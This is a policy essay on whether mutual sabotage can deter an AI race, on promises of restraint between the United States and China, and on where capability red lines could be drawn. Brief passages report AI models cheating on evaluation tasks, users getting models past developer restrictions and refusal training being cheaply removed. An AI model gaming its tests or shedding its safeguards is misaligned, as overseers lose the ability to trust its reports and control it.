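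Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons will survive and reach their targets, nobody is likely to lose control of them, and both sides know all this. They judged that MAIM clearly lacks four of these, including a recognisable trigger and a shared understanding of the rules, and that the other three are doubtful.

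Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that critics had taken the comparison with MAD too literally. Unlike MAD, which is a threat to retaliate, MAIM is a threat to act first, which they likened to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear deterrence has had to last for generations, but they wanted MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments could check on each other well enough to replace it.

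A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why the threat has to come before the race ends. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of launching the strike. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. If the rival could not hit back, D would be zero and the prize would only have to be worth more than 100. The paper argues that whoever loses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work, could not hit back, because the winner would dominate it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the disaster too. Waiting and retaliating later, which keeps nuclear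 powers safe, would not work in either case.

### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that an attack would achieve much, because the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere, and developers may learn to spread the work over many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, added that sabotage cannot stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, which will let developers build the same system with less equipment. On this view, sabotage can at most delay development.

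Hendrycks and Khoja replied that frontier AI is vulnerable now. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down, which is part of the saboteur's goal.

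Past sabotage suggests that an attack can delay a programme, but does not show that the delay would be long enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars between countries skilled at them. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still considered it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme.

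Even effective sabotage may not deter. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as it does when a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. If W is the value of achieving dominance, C the value of holding back and D the value of trying and being sabotaged, the brinkmanship formula, (W − C)/(W − D), gives the chance of successful sabotage above which the state will not try. When C is close to D, as their argument implies, that chance is close to 1.

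With W at 10 and C at 0, a 10 per cent risk of nuclear disaster was enough to deter. If the state risks only a failed project, so that D is, say, −1, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time. Some of the measures meant to make MAIM safer, such as remote data centres and limited cyberattacks, keep D close to zero, which weakens the threat. But if a state expects to share in the benefits of slower progress, holding back becomes more attractive. With C at 6, a 36 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough.

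Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point without using algebra. They do not expect states to pursue dominance regardless of the consequences, but they think the threat would be useful even against a state that did. It could push the state to use less dangerous methods than a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. If the state fortified its projects and refused all inspection, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

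This evidence would be less clear than they suggest. Companies also need strong security to keep out thieves, and a government that told them to remain vulnerable to Chinese intelligence could hardly be sure that criminals wouldn't get in too.

### Who attacked, and what happens next

Nuclear deterrence depends on attribution because the victim has to know whom to strike. Wildeford and Delaney expected attribution to be hard with AI, since an advanced system could imitate another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start a project even if no one would learn who sabotaged it.

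*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. That cover is useful when an attack is meant only to stop a project, but less so when it is also meant to warn a rival that it has gone too far, as Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to do. A developer who blames a software bug has received no warning and will try again. If the developer discovers the sabotage but blames the wrong country, that mistake may make matters worse. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing, and Washington might easily suspect Beijing first.

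Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a state could be sure of retaliating after an AI-enabled attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this objection, too, judges MAIM as if it were MAD, because under MAIM a state would sabotage a project when it saw a threat, without waiting to be attacked.

But Wildeford and Delaney were more worried that the victim of sabotage might retaliate. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Sabotage by missile would be even more dangerous because, as Delaney notes, China apparently has no long-range missile that Washington would know was non-nuclear if China fired it at the United States.

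Hendrycks and Khoja have only a partial answer to this. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as proportionate self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they grasp what superintelligence could do, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may eventually be right, but the first state to carry out such an attack would have to rely on its victim having already accepted this view.

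### Escalation with and without the threat

Any danger in MAIM has to be weighed against the danger of doing without it. Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics blame the proposal for risks that come from the race itself, such as poor intelligence about a rival's progress. They argue that frightened governments would consider attacking even without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least slow them down.

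Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, could not determine whether deterrence or racing carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They worry most that AI could make data centres very hard to hack, so that MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone. A government might then fire at a site because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there.

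They also point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. One of them may not have heard of it, just as the Soviet submarine commanders off Cuba apparently never received the American signalling instructions. Because the technology keeps changing, the two sides would also have to keep renewing their shared understanding.

Even by their own account of the race, a threat of sabotage could help deter racing. In the usual version, each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. In their account, racing alone is worth only 3, because the leader may not achieve dominance, and a mutual race is worth only 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer clearly the best choice. But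 a state with these payoffs still loses nothing by racing. It gets 3 either way if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. A modest chance of sabotage would make racing alone worth less than 3, giving each state a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

### Clear or vague threats

MAIM combines clarity about some parts of the threat with ambiguity, at least at first, about others. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge and that both sides should understand the order of the steps in advance. The triggers for those steps are less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja name a recursion as one trigger, but they argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. They would start with vague limits and have governments clarify them through regular talks. They reject, however, threats that rest on empty terms, such as a threat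 to act when a rival reaches "AGI".

Delaney illustrates the usual argument for a vague trigger with Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew none would ever be shot down. Hendrycks and Khoja mention American generals who have indicated they might answer a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, but it is hard to know whether the threat was the reason, as with Saddam's chemical weapons.

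The power grid example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney thought the same kind of vague nuclear threat might deter China from sabotaging American AI. If such threats prevent cyberattacks, they may protect the data centres that must stay exposed for MAIM to work.

A vague trigger causes a further problem when the work has already begun. Pilots can stay away from a border, but a company told to stop dangerous work has to know which work to stop. Wildeford and Delaney think there may be no natural line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) casts doubt on whether rivals could reliably see who had crossed one.

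A government can be vague in public and still decide privately what it would do. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should want contingency plans for it, so that a leader who suddenly decides to stop a rival's project has better options. Such plans would also reduce the danger Sagan described, that a president who has hinted at a response will feel obliged to improvise one.

### A posture for protecting American AI

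Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend a similar division between private plans and public statements. Their July agenda, based on interviews and a workshop with security experts, calls for a detailed, largely classified framework to guide American agencies and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. The framework would match kinds of attack to levels of response, such as sanctions or diplomatic measures. The public statement would leave the exact response open, so that a president could respond in proportion without having to reveal how the government knew who was responsible.

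Their aim, however, is to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, whereas MAIM relies on those acts being possible. The idea of protecting AI with threats is older than MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

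The United States would struggle to follow both kinds of advice. If it promised severe punishment for sabotage while preparing to sabotage China's projects, Beijing would probably copy the promise, and each side would be threatening sabotage while vowing to punish it. The two approaches also conflict over cybersecurity. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of security, because rivals who could neither see nor hack a project might turn to missiles. Gekker and colleagues want the companies' models protected as well as possible.

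They acknowledge that a public statement carries its own risks. By naming AI companies as strategic assets, Washington might draw attention to how valuable and poorly protected they are. It would also be making promises about property it doesn't own, so it would have to decide what the companies must do for themselves and when the government would step in.

In October 2024 the American government made protecting AI from foreign spies a top intelligence priority. But according to Gekker and colleagues, by July 2026 it had still not said how it would respond to theft or sabotage, and no office was responsible for deciding this. The safety accord that companies signed at the White House in September and the incident channel with China deal with other problems. A government could adopt the classified half of a response policy in secret, but then its rivals would have no reason to be deterred.

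Two of MAIM's early critics at RAND have since proposed alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI development and the systems around it more resilient, so that countries would have less to fear from an attack and less to gain from launching one. Like MAIM, it draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, but it would reduce the vulnerability that MAIM tries to preserve. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats.

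## The case for reassurance and restraint

Mazarr's proposal to replace threats with assurances is based on the view that a government would consider attacking a rival's AI project mainly because it feared what the rival would do after succeeding. If so, the leader in AI could protect itself by convincing others that it would not use its lead to destroy them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and Oliver Guest of IAPS examine how the United States might demonstrate restraint. They call it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" when a state that could trample its rivals decides not to. A restrained United States could still build the most powerful AI, but it would have to give up using that AI to trample rivals and make others believe that it had.

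Some Americans would see this promise as a concession to China. Patell and Guest reply that it would serve American interests, because a war with a power of China's size would be extremely damaging even if America won. Telling Beijing that private companies, not the government, are building the technology would do little to reassure it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

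### Assurance as half of a threat

Schelling held that a threat deters only if it comes with an assurance that the target will be safe if it complies. A person ordered to stand still by a gunman has no reason to obey if he expects to be shot anyway.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 units in an attack. It expects an 80 per cent chance of attack if it defies a threat and a 10 per cent chance if it complies, so complying reduces its expected loss by 70. If it comes to think the chance of attack after complying is 70 per cent, complying reduces its expected loss by only 10, and it has much less reason to comply even though it believes the threat as much as before.

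Governments facing American demands tend to remember Libya. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. NATO intervened because he was attacking his own people, not because of his weapons programmes, but North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

A threat to sabotage AI projects has the same weakness. If China stopped its most advanced work under American pressure, it would depend on American goodwill once American companies finished theirs. Chinese leaders who expected the worst from an American lead would have little reason to comply.

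### Making a promise expensive

Any government can promise to behave well, so the promise is believable only if the government gives something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it. Fearon described two ways to make threats believable, tied hands and sunk costs. The political scientist Kai Quek later added two more signals, instalment costs and reducible costs, and Patell and Guest apply all four to a promise of restraint.

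| Signal | When does the state pay? | Does keeping the promise save it anything? | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise | The president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The government funds research on making AI models respect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, perhaps every year | No | It commits itself to paying for permanent audits of those models |
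| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: it recovers some or all of the payment | It hands assets to a third party, which returns them if it keeps its word |

Sunk costs are a poor way to make a promise of restraint credible. They help make a threat credible because the most determined government will accept the largest cost, but with a promise of restraint, the government willing to accept the largest cost is the dangerous one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate its rivals. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government from making the promise would therefore deter the restrained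 one too. Instalment costs fail in the same way, because the government owes them however it behaves.

Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the government will want to do later. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least as large as the gain from trampling, V<sub>D</sub>:

V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m

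The promise need not reveal anything about the government that makes it. An aggressive government would usually make it too, refusing only if it preferred an immediate war both to keeping its word and to breaking it. If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces.

### Why a decisive lead weakens the promise

Patell and Guest call their main difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty has to restrain America after it has won a decisive lead, when it would have far more to gain than it does now.

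Suppose an aggressive government would gain only 50 from an attack today, because its rival could still do a lot of damage in return. By breaking its promise not to attack, it would also lose 60 in alliances, trade and votes. That would leave it 10 worse off, so it has reason to keep the promise. After it wins a decisive lead, the rival can no longer hit back, and the same attack is worth 500. With the same penalty of 60, the government gains 440 by breaking its word. The penalty would probably shrink as well, since other countries would have fewer ways to punish a much stronger state. The rival can work this out before the lead exists, so it has reason to discount the promise from the start.

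Voters might punish the government for breaking a promise when foreigners couldn't, but the survey by Levy and colleagues suggests that voters are more forgiving of broken promises to stay out of a conflict than of empty threats. Americans might mind even less if breaking the promise seemed to benefit them.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A president who means what he says may leave office, or may develop new ambitions once dominance is within reach. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, under a different president, Russia seized Crimea.

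If p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost of a preventive war to the rival and V<sub>B</sub> its loss if America tramples it, the rival holds off only if:

p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>

If c is 20 and V<sub>B</sub> is 100, the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent. If the war might turn nuclear and c rises to 80, it will tolerate up to 80 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore make reassurance easier by giving a frightened rival a strong reason to wait.

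In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty larger than V<sub>D</sub> would restrain even an aggressive successor, although they present type shift as able to break a promise backed by a sufficient penalty. A change of government matters if the penalty was too small or if the successor values dominance more than anyone expected. A big enough penalty would therefore solve both problems, but it would be hard to find one that a president would accept and a dominant state could not escape.

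### Removing the option to attack

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. America could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even if the government orders it.

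Developers cannot yet make such a guarantee, although a rival who was sure of it would have nothing to fear. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The rival would also have to check that America had no other system hidden away. Even a model that always behaved as its developers intended could help with ordinary science that later produced a weapon, and the weapon would work without the model.

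AI systems also help to build their successors, so each would have to refuse to work on one that lacked the guarantee. This could be dangerous, because a guarantee that nobody can remove would limit developers' ability to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

### From model rules to escrow

Since no measure offers a full guarantee, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker ones. The easiest is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. The government could also create a public process for changing these rules and require an audit whenever someone removes them. A determined president could still get around these measures, but would have to involve more people, some of whom might object or tell others.

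Limits built into AI chips would be harder to evade. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would restrict what the chips can run, but the technology may take several years to develop. It would also have to deal with ordinary research that leads to weapons.

Institutional checks could start sooner. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. Any new law would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but a strike with AI-enabled weapons might use no troops and be over in hours. The president might also carry it out as a covert action, which he can sometimes disclose to only eight members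 of Congress. New rules could also backfire by suggesting to China that the United States would soon have such weapons.

None of these measures imposes a penalty close to the value of a decisive lead. Escrow might, at least in theory, because the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. But if it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

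The size of the deposit is a harder problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer, so Patell and Guest suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. A dominant America might also take its deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the country holding the deposit at the same time as its victim. Chips held abroad would also be easier for others to steal or sabotage, which Gekker and colleagues want to prevent.

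Some of their other proposals depend on machines to enforce the promise. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or that disable themselves on entering another country's airspace. Under "automatic degradation", an American first strike would trigger the loss of American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. Either side might try to fool the sensors.

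Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions returned. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty can depend on other governments to carry it out.

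Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic schemes today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

Washington and Beijing have already tried a much less demanding assurance. After Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. The wording leaves both armed forces free to use AI for warning, targeting and advice.

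Biden and Xi's promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons required almost nothing of either country. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and neither agreed to inspections. Sullivan told reporters that the promise did not come from any concern that either country was about to give AI such control, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

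The principle of human control has survived a change of American president, at least in words, which is modest evidence against the type shift problem. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that little further cooperation followed the 2024 statement until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In September the Chinese account of their Washington meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes as an echo of the 2024 statement.

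The US-Chinese commitment to keep humans in charge of military AI has become broader but no firmer. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise on military operations that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would work, or how anyone would monitor it.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They can do this without breaking the 2024 promise. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

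There is no public evidence that either side has broken its promise, but this is weak evidence that they would keep a promise they wanted to break. A promise that is harder to keep would be a better test. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. This would be harder for armed forces that want to act at machine speed, because they would have to wait for a human to start such an attack.

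Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreements where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Traditional arms control currently offers little by comparison. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

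### How much reassurance does a rival need?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that promises cannot reassure states about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, China would have to rely on its ability to sabotage American AI.

The power shift problem is hardest to solve when a rival is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. Patell and Guest accept that a believable promise of restraint would then be difficult to make and might need technical breakthroughs. But a real rival would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America is on course to get it, and whether America would use it to trample anyone. The promise only has to reduce the overall risk enough to make waiting better than war for the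 rival.

A rival that tolerates a 20 per cent risk might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that America would get one if so, and an 80 per cent chance that America would then use it to trample the rival. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If an American promise lowers the last figure to 60 per cent, the risk falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits, even though it still thinks America would probably break its word.

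This reply is convincing as long as the rival's other two doubts last. If both disappeared, the same promise would leave the rival facing a 60 per cent risk. A leader in AI therefore has reason to start reassuring its rival early, when a weak promise may be enough and a stronger one would still require it to give up relatively little.

American officials are sending mixed signals. Patell and Guest think consistent statements over time could make a rival less suspicious, but Trump has said of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins". A promise needs to last only until the rival catches up or gains some other protection, but American policy is to delay that. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, The Straits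 Times reported. Washington has its own reasons for the controls, but the longer they keep China behind, the longer Beijing would have to trust an American promise.

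## Can a line be drawn on a capability that grows by degrees?

A government that promises restraint has to specify what it will not do, and one that threatens sabotage has to specify what would trigger the sabotage. Both need a line that the other side can recognise, and there are few obvious places to draw one for AI.

### Where limits hold

Schelling thought the nuclear firebreak was one of several limits that held because they were conspicuous. Another was the rule against poison gas, which the armies in Europe largely did not use against each other during the Second World War. Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* that each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the only rule that needed no further explanation, even though a rule that allowed gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, might have made sense.

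Geography provided similar limits in Korea, where the Yalu River marked the border with China and the 38th parallel became a natural place for a stalemate. In Indochina the United States supplied French forces with equipment but sent no troops. Schelling thought the United States could have added aircraft and still convinced others that it would stop there. If it had sent some ground troops, nobody could have known how many more would follow.

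A limit can hold even if it is arbitrary. Lines of latitude, for example, have no military meaning, but they are on everybody's map. In passages from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asked why a small nuclear bomb should differ from conventional explosives of the same power. He answered that everybody believes it does, and expects everybody else to believe it. He described a "lumpy, discrete world" in which rivals recognise differences in kind more easily than differences in amount.

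### Salami tactics

When a capability or an intrusion grows gradually, a rival can advance in steps too small to provoke a response. This method is known as salami tactics. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have removed his opponents by "cutting them off like slices of salami". Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

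Suppose a rival can reach its goal in ten steps, each of which does the defender 10 units of harm. A war would do the defender 30 units of harm and prevent the remaining steps, but it would not reverse earlier ones. No single step does enough harm to justify a war, but all ten would do 100 units, so a defender who knew that the rival would take them all should fight at the start. After six steps, a war would still prevent 40 units of harm, but after seven it would prevent only 30, which is no more than the war itself would do.

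The defender seldom knows how far the rival will go. Let r be the chance that the rival will take all the remaining steps, and assume that otherwise it will stop where it is. After k steps, fighting is worthwhile only if:

r × (100 − 10k) > 30

To justify a war, the defender needs r to be above one third after one step, one half after four, and three quarters after six. It learns more about its rival with each step, but it also needs to be more certain.

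A conspicuous line helps because a rival reveals more by crossing it than by taking a step that looks much like the last one. If both sides know that the fourth step crosses a border, a rival who takes it anyway has shown that it probably won't stop, and the defender can reasonably raise its estimate of r.

Maass finds that salami tactics appeal most to a state when the victim would lose a lot by retaliating, the victim is unlikely to reverse each gain, the gains are easy to make, and the state can calm fears about what it will take next. A company that releases a slightly better AI model every few months to meet customer demand satisfies most of these conditions, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

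Schelling suggested that a defender whose line is unclear get a reputation for occasionally overreacting, which he compared to placing booby traps at random. If each of the ten steps carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the rival would face a 65 per cent chance of war by the end. But the defender would have to be willing to start a war over a single step worth 10, and its unwillingness to do that was the original problem.

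### Drawing lines on uranium

States have already tried to draw lines on uranium enrichment, which is a gradual process. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) illustrated this with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves 140 and raises the share to 5 per cent, enough for reactor fuel. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 per cent. A country then has to remove only 27 more to reach about 90 per cent, the level used in bombs.

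Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in units of separative work. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculated that producing ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 per cent, takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent, the level bomb designers are said to prefer. The figures below use the same method.

| Enrichment | Work already done | Typical use | Line at this level |
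|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | About 64% | Fuel for power reactors | The 2015 nuclear deal set this as Iran's limit |
| 20% | About 90% | Fuel for some research reactors | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium above this level as highly enriched |
| 60% | About 97% | Rare in civilian work | None in general use |
| 90% | Over 99% | Nuclear weapons | The usual meaning of "weapons-grade" |

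The line that seems most natural, at weapons-grade uranium, therefore comes when almost all the enrichment work is done. It also leaves out some workable bombs, because uranium enriched to 60 per cent can already produce a powerful explosion, Holdren notes, though the weapon would be heavier or weaker than one made with weapons-grade material.

On 27 September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a picture of a bomb at the United Nations. According to the UN General Assembly's summary, he argued that a clear line might have prevented several past conflicts, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* reports that he divided enrichment into three stages and wanted to stop Iran before it finished the second, medium enrichment. Good Morning America reported that he put Iran 70 per cent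 of the way to a bomb and his line at 90 per cent. Those figures closely match the share of the work done by the time uranium is enriched to 5 and 20 per cent, so his line was early enough to leave some time for a response.

Iran then kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent below the amount that analysts thought Israel had in mind, partly by converting some of it into material for reactor fuel. In an interim agreement in November 2013, it promised to stop enriching to that level. Israel's line may have helped, although Iran was also under heavy sanctions. But a line on one quantity leaves a rival free to make progress on another. While staying below the line, Iran had installed more and better centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross it later.

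The 2015 deal set a more precise limit, 3.67 per cent enrichment, which inspectors could check. Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limit in 2019. Iran returned to 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, has stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent since that April. It had about 441 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium by June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, estimated that this would be enough for nine weapons after further enrichment, and that one group of 175 advanced centrifuges could enrich enough for one weapon every 25 days.

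Uranium enrichment is easier to limit than AI capability because it is easier to measure and most civilian users need only the lower levels. A government that bans uranium enriched to 60 per cent gives up very little electricity. The most capable AI models, however, are often the ones customers want most.

### Candidate lines for AI

The closest equivalent to an enrichment level is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked the order. Like 20 per cent enrichment, these thresholds are round numbers that don't mark a natural boundary.

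A line based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A government would have to keep lowering its line to prevent the same capability, and each new line would cover more ordinary businesses. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training by refining it or connecting it to other software.

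A government could avoid this problem by drawing the line at what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2026 METR gave one model three different time horizons, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

The way testers score cheating can decide whether a model has crossed a line. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at day-long tasks, of which it succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the testers count cheating as failure, 60 per cent if they count it as success, and 50 per cent if they exclude those attempts. A government that had threatened to act when a rival's model could do a day's work would have to choose one of these methods, and its rival could reasonably choose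 another.

Companies' own danger levels come closer to the differences in kind that Schelling thought rivals could recognise. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. But "many" and "well-defended" are matters of judgement, like Obama's "whole bunch" of chemical weapons. OpenAI also wrote the definition and decided when a model met it. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

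OpenAI uses its "Critical" level to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it has some reason to report honestly when a model reaches it. But if another government announced that it would sabotage any project that reached "Critical", the company would have a strong reason to find that its next model fell just short, and outsiders would lose a useful warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the line at recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. In principle this line is conspicuous, because "no humans" is as simple as "no gas". But a company could keep a few people to approve the machines' decisions and claim that it had not crossed the line.

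In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Even if both figures are right, they would not show where to draw the line. Companies long ago crossed the simplest low limit, which is no use of AI in AI research, and the simplest high limit, which is AI research with no humans involved, may come too late.

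Governments would also have trouble judging how close any of these lines was. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives an example from biology. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. An official who drew a line at that level in 2016 would have expected it to be decades away.

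### MIRI's objection to MAIM

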